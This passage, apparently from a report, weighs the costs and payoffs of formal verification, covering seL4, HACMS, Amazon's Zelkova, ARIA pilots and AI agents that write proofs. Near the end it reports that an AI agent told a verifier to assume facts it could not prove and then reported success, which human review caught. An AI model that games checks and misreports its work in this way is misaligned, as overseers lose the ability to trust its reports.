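Clinical trial design has the best starting point, because Yang, Thompson and Sklar had already proved a limit on false positives for a realistic trial with 800 patients. A pilot in this field could work on cases the proof left out, such as trials with patients who drop out or with more than four unknown recovery rates.

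Mobile networks and ageing infrastructure differ mainly in how fast they produce evidence. A busy mobile network handles 30,000 calls in a short time, enough to test a limit of one dropped call in 10,000 if the calls are independent. If an engineer watches 1,000 bridges for ten years and none collapses, the same reasoning supports a limit of only about one collapse per 3,300 bridges a year. That limit also assumes a constant risk, which is doubtful for ageing bridges. A guarantee for a bridge therefore has to rely much more on a physical model of corrosion and load.

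### Two systems in daily use

Formal specification has worked for years in some systems outside ARIA's programme. Paris opened the driverless Métro line 14 in October 1998. Matra Transport wrote the safety-critical part of the line's control software, about 86,000 lines of code, with the B method, in which engineers turn a formal specification into a program in small steps, each with a proof. Thierry Lecomte and colleagues reported in 2007 that nobody had found a bug in this software after the proofs were complete, either in testing or in nine years of service.

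The proofs cover the software's decisions, such as when a train must brake, and assume that the brakes and sensors perform as specified. That assumption is easier to defend on line 14 than on a road, because the trains run in a closed tunnel and the same organisation controls the track, the vehicles and the timetable. The software can also fall back to a safe state by stopping the train if it cannot confirm that the track ahead is clear, although this causes a delay.

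Amazon's cloud service provides the other example. Customers write rules about who may read or change their stored files. A request r succeeds if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "deny" rule does:

allowed(r) = (some allow rule matches r) ∧ ¬(some deny rule matches r)

Here ∧ means "and". A program called Zelkova translates a customer's rules into this form, then uses a solver to check whether any request from a stranger would be allowed. Suppose a hospital wants to give a supplier access to its stored X-ray images from the supplier's own internet addresses, but an employee enters far too wide a range. A test with a few outside addresses might miss the mistake, whereas the solver covers every possible address and returns one that should have been blocked. Neha Rungta of Amazon reported in 2022 that the company's solvers were answering a billion such queries a day.

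The cloud rules need almost no model of the outside world, because the solver analyses the same text that the computer enforces. Amazon's later service for checking chatbots lacks this advantage. It must first translate English into a form the solver can analyse, and in An and colleagues' main test it approved only 15% of the correct answers. The two services use similar solvers, so most of the difference comes from the translation.

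The specifications are also easy to reuse. Nearly every customer wants to know whether strangers can read private files, so Amazon could write that question once and apply it to millions of sets of rules. Similarly, every railway needs to keep its trains apart. A clinical trial or drug factory has more requirements of its own, which somebody has to collect and check at each site.

The homes in the GradMAP study have no safe state to fall back on, as a train does when it brakes. If all 1,000 devices switched off, the solar panels and ordinary electricity use would still change the voltage, and the controllers could not control either. An operator could create a safe state by adding equipment, such as a switch that disconnects a home's solar panels when its local voltage gets too high. A team could then try to prove that these switches keep the voltage below the upper limit whatever the AI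 controllers do, which is a much smaller problem than certifying 1,000 neural networks. The homes would lose some solar power whenever the switches operated, and low voltage would need a separate remedy.

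## What formalisation costs and when it pays

Whether an operator should pay for verified safety switches, or for anything larger, depends on the cost of the work as well as the danger. Most published cost figures come from software projects, where developers can count lines of code and months of labour. These figures are a good guide to the cost of proof, but they are little help in estimating the cost of finding out what a hospital or a grid operator needs.

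### Six kinds of work

Formalisation involves six kinds of work, which become more expensive for different reasons.

| Work | Effect of system size | Effect of more stakeholders | Effect of frequent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation: finding out what people need | Small if the parts are alike | Large | Repeats when aims or rules change |
| Modelling | Grows with the number of different parts and links | Small | Repeats when the system changes |
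| Specification | Small, unless size brings new requirements | Grows with the number of requirements | Repeats when requirements change |
| Checking the statement | Grows with the number of assumptions | Each group has cases to judge | Repeats after every revision |
| Proof or solving | Often steep | Small | Repeats in part or in full |
| Upkeep | There is more to redo | More people ask for changes | Large |

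A network with 1,000 identical batteries needs only one battery model, although the solver still has to handle all 1,000. Adding stakeholder groups increases the work faster because any two groups may want incompatible things, and going from four groups to ten raises the number of pairs from six to 45. Agreeing on the wording also takes time. RTX and the researchers who extended NASA's FRET tool spent about 30 hours checking 21 formulas, or almost an hour and a half on each. At that rate, 200 requirements would take nearly 300 hours.

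### What seL4 cost

The developers of the seL4 microkernel published an unusually full breakdown of their effort, which Klein (2009) reports.

| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification of what the kernel does | 4 person-months |
| Design, prototype and C code | 2.2 person-years |
| Executable specification, translated from the prototype | 3 person-months |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
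| Proof tools, languages and libraries | 9 person-years |

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it, says the proof covers 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C.

The abstract specification of seL4 took less than 2% of the effort. The share is likely to be higher in other organisations, because seL4's designers and verifiers worked together and could decide for themselves what the kernel should do. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the specification, so some of the effort counted as proof went into getting the specification right.

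Klein expected a similar proof for another kernel to take 6 person-years instead of 20, because the tools now existed. The kernel and proof together would take 8 person-years, twice the estimate for ordinary development with no assurance. Klein also compares the proof with certification under the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Certifying seL4 at the second-highest level would have cost $87 million by an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line. Trustworthy Systems puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, or $5 million at an assumed $200,000 per person-year. But a customer or regulator may still require the certificate.

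Verification found 144 defects in the C code. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already found 16, but that was fairly light use of the code, so serious testing would probably have found more.

The effort needed to verify a system does not depend only on its number of lines. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) compares eight verified systems, including CompCert, a compiler that took 3 person-years, and seL4, an operating-system kernel that took 13, not counting work on its tools. The paper suggests two reasons why the kernel took longer. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves like the original, but a kernel needs a long specification. A compiler also works in separate passes that people can verify one at a time, whereas the parts of a kernel depend on each other.

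The same dependence made some changes to seL4 much harder to verify than others. A new command that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke many *invariants*, which are conditions that must always hold, and verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

### What HACMS bought

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tried to make vehicles secure without verifying all their software. It ran in three 18-month phases. One team worked on a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

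For the quadcopter, the team proved that the software uses memory safely and rejects any malformed or unauthenticated message. It also proved that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that arrives. On both aircraft, the computer that communicates with the ground ran seL4, which isolated the critical software from untrusted software, such as a camera program.

Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that professional attackers had taken over the original quadcopter in flight and compromised the helicopter within an hour. After the second phase, the attackers had six weeks and all the source code but could not break into either aircraft remotely. When the team then gave them full control of the part of the computer that ran the camera software, the attackers could destroy the camera program but not reach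 the flight controls. By the end of the programme, they had found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts.

The guarantee did not cover radio jamming or an attacker with an authorised user's credentials, and the researchers assumed the hardware was correct. Six weeks of failed attacks are strong evidence but not proof, although they tested connections and assumptions that the proofs left out.

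The air-vehicle project had a budget of US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. This paid five organisations to develop tools and work on both aircraft, so only part of it went to securing the helicopter. Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's software with some support from the researchers, which suggests that later users of the tools could spend much less.

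### What ARIA's pilots were budgeted to cost

The best public figure for the cost of formalising a problem outside software is the budget of ARIA's 2024 call, which offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for 12 to 15 months, or roughly £540,000 each. Nine teams joined, so if they shared all the money, they received an average of £600,000 each. The money was for requirements, models and tests, but not for a deployed product.

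The call also planned just over £8 million for a second phase, in which two to four teams would each receive about £2 million to £4 million to build a proof of concept and then a product. For a team that completed both phases, the formalisation work would account for between a tenth and a fifth of the total funding.

There seems to be no reliable industry-wide figure for the share of a project that goes into modelling or specification. Fisher and colleagues' table, for example, gives only total development times. The shares for seL4 and the ARIA pilots differ so much partly because the pilot teams had to find out what their customers needed, and partly because the two budgets divide the work differently.

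### Proof has become much cheaper

The same kind of work now costs far less. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel used for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has 1.6 million, of which the agents wrote about 1.3 million and other programs generated the rest. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers. The researchers typed 6,058 instructions, half of them no longer than 13 words.

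Even if both researchers worked on it every day, the xv6 proof took about one person-year, compared with 20 for seL4's. The xv6 proof covers several processors running at once and many details of the hardware, which the 2009 seL4 proof left out. But it does not show that the system ever responds, whereas the seL4 team proved that every call to the kernel finishes.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports similar savings at the German company secunet. AI agents wrote and verified three security modules with about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in AI charges. One module took six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks to produce something comparable. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, based on this comparison alone. The proofs for these modules rule out errors such as reading outside the permitted memory, but do not show that the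 modules compute the right result.

Larger programs remain difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects with human-reviewed specifications. The best agent wrote and fully verified 27 of them, and no agent did so for ten others. The failures were concentrated on properties that involve several modules. Such properties also made seL4 expensive.

Proving no longer requires a specialised AI system. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* describes a 2026 experiment in which an ordinary coding agent wrote complete proofs of individual lemmas. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) organised agents better and cut costs by up to 31% compared with the strongest competing system.

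The largest example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge made with Anthropic's Claude and released in November 2026. It has 17 million lines, written for the proof assistant Lean, which is 85 times as many as seL4's proof. Independent programs checked it within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but finding the proof took months of expert guidance. By contrast, Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the 377 results OpenAI had released in October came from a single prompt each.

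### Whether the right statement has become cheaper too

In all these projects, somebody had already settled most of what to prove. Experts had vetted the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge released the proof. Philipp's agents worked from published security standards, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could decide for themselves what to prove about their kernel. HASH, by contrast, had to interview dozens of supply-chain managers.

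Some evidence suggests that AI has made it easier to improve a statement. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubted a specification, they asked an agent to prove it anyway, and they could often see what was wrong from where the proof failed. After one agent spent two days revising an unworkable design, two others reviewed it about ten times in a few hours and found problems that the first had missed. In Vero, an agent could prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed errors that human reviewers had overlooked.

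AI can also write many of the intermediate specifications that a verifier needs. *SpecAgent* (2026) did this for C programs in 28 minutes and for 62 cents on average, whereas people had spent five months specifying and verifying one real program. The programs differed, however, and such specifications describe what each part of the code does rather than what its users want.

In the xv6 project, by contrast, changing specifications was the slowest part of the work, because each problem tended to appear only after the researchers had fixed the last one. Late in the project, they discovered that their theorem about recovering files after a crash was worthless, because it assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk, which left nothing to recover. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but nobody had read all of it.

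The researchers also ran 77 tests comparing their hardware model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. For instance, the model's disk always handled requests in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes did not. AI agents wrote the test programs, which reduced the human work, but people still had to confirm which behaviour was correct.

Philipp's agent swapped two fields when it calculated the keys for a secure connection. Every proof passed, and the error appeared only when the program tried to communicate with independently written software. Another time, the agent told the verifier to assume the facts it could not prove, then reported success. Human review caught this, so the agent's work still needs human supervision. AI systems that question users about a new problem also still often miss important facts.

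The amount people have to audit can be small. The main xv6 theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of the project's own definitions, plus 21,000 lines from an existing model of the processor. The researchers did not need to read the rest of the 1.6 million lines.

Reducing the effort needed for proof helps a project more when proof makes up a larger share of the total effort. Proof took 88% of the effort on seL4, so a twentyfold reduction in proof effort would have cut the total from about 23 person-years to about 4. If proof and solving take only 20% of the effort in a supply-chain project, the same reduction saves 19% of the total.

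### An illustrative payback

Suppose an organisation spends £540,000 on formalising its problem. The resulting system gains £400,000 a year compared with present practice, and upkeep costs £130,000 a year. The time to recover the money is:

£540,000 / (£400,000 − £130,000) = 2 years

This assumes the organisation can use the formal statement with software it already has. Each of the other cases in the table changes the example in one or two ways.

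| Case | Payback |
|---|---|
| Original example | 2 years |
| The organisation also builds a product for £2 million | 9.4 years |
| Five sites, with £100,000 to adapt the statement to each extra site | 8 months |
| Five sites and a £2 million product | 2.2 years |
| A quarter of the formalisation has to be repeated every year | 4 years |
| Half of the formalisation has to be repeated every year | Never |

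The five-site cases assume that every site has the same gain and upkeep as the first. This is plausible for pharmacies that use the same ordering system, but less so for factories that make different drugs. Each site has to check the model's assumptions against its own records, and an error in the shared statement would affect them all. Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying components that many systems can use, such as kernels and compilers, for much the same reason that reuse helps here.

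Frequent remodelling can cancel the benefit. Repeating half of the formalisation costs £270,000 a year, which equals the gain left after upkeep. A warehouse that changes its layout and suppliers every few months may therefore gain nothing, even if its problem is easy to formalise.

AI reduces the work of maintaining a proof mainly when the statement being proved stays the same. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent update their proof for 26 new versions of xv6, and the median update took 35 minutes. Most of the new versions only moved code to different addresses. The longest update took 12 hours, partly because the specification had changed too. If half of the £130,000 in the example pays for redoing proofs, and AI makes that work almost free, the payback period falls only from 2 years to 1.6.

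### The price of caution and of the wrong problem

A guarantee can also make the system more expensive to run. Suppose the gain of £400,000 is a 10% saving on yearly costs of £4 million. If cautious assumptions add 3% to those costs, the gain falls by £120,000 a year and the payback period rises to 3.6 years. If they add 6%, as the voltage limits did on the test day in the GradMAP study, it rises to 18 years. Better measurements may then be worth more than a better proof, because they allow the assumptions to cover narrower ranges.

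Verified software has a similar performance penalty. A basic operation in seL4 took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 in an unverified rival, and a verified web browser was 24% slower than its ordinary counterpart. Fisher and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the work of proof rather than anything inherent in verified code. Each optimisation needs more proof, so developers stop optimising once the speed is acceptable. Making proofs easier may therefore also make verified software faster.

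The team may also formalise the wrong problem. The original example brings in £1.35 million over five years after upkeep, but if the statement turns out to be useless, it brings in nothing and the team loses the £540,000. The project therefore needs at least a 40% chance of success to break even on average. At 70%, the expected profit is £405,000.

Suppose the team spends the first £50,000 of its budget on an early trial with a small version of the problem, and this exposes half of the projects that would have failed. The team then avoids spending the other £490,000 in 15% of cases, and the expected profit rises to about £479,000. These calculations leave out the most expensive outcome, in which nobody notices that the statement is wrong and people rely on a correct proof of it.

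### Compared with testing and supervision

If a realistic simulator exists, tens of thousands of test runs may cost very little, so a proof is worth its extra cost only if it reduces the remaining risk by enough. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious failure is 1% for a system that has passed its tests and 0.1% for one with a proof. This reduction is worth £400,000 a year only if a failure costs at least about £44 million. A regional blackout could easily cost that much, but a late delivery of bandages would not.

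Whether a proof is worth buying also depends on who pays for the failures it would prevent. Fisher and colleagues point out that society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for flaws in their code. A supplier that would not have to pay for a blackout has little financial reason to buy a proof, even if the public would gain far more than the proof costs. Liability or regulation can give the supplier a reason to buy it.

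An organisation that pays for a proof still has to pay for tests. Fisher and colleagues recommend testing first because it removes obvious bugs more cheaply than verification does. But at Philipp's average of about €50 and five hours of supervision per module, a proof can be worthwhile for code that nobody would previously have considered verifying.

Human supervision costs less than a proof to set up but more to run. Staffing one post day and night, or 8,760 hours a year, takes five or six people. At an assumed £60,000 each, that is more than £300,000 a year per site. But supervisors can deal with events outside the model, such as the hospital that phoned to say it could borrow medicine from a neighbour, so removing them entirely would be unwise.

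An organisation could more realistically save money by having each supervisor watch more sites. If a guarantee let one team watch five sites instead of one, the organisation would save about £1.3 million a year, far more than the £400,000 in the example. But the team could be overwhelmed if several sites needed help at once, as they might in a regional power cut. The organisation would have to include such events in the model or keep extra staff on call.
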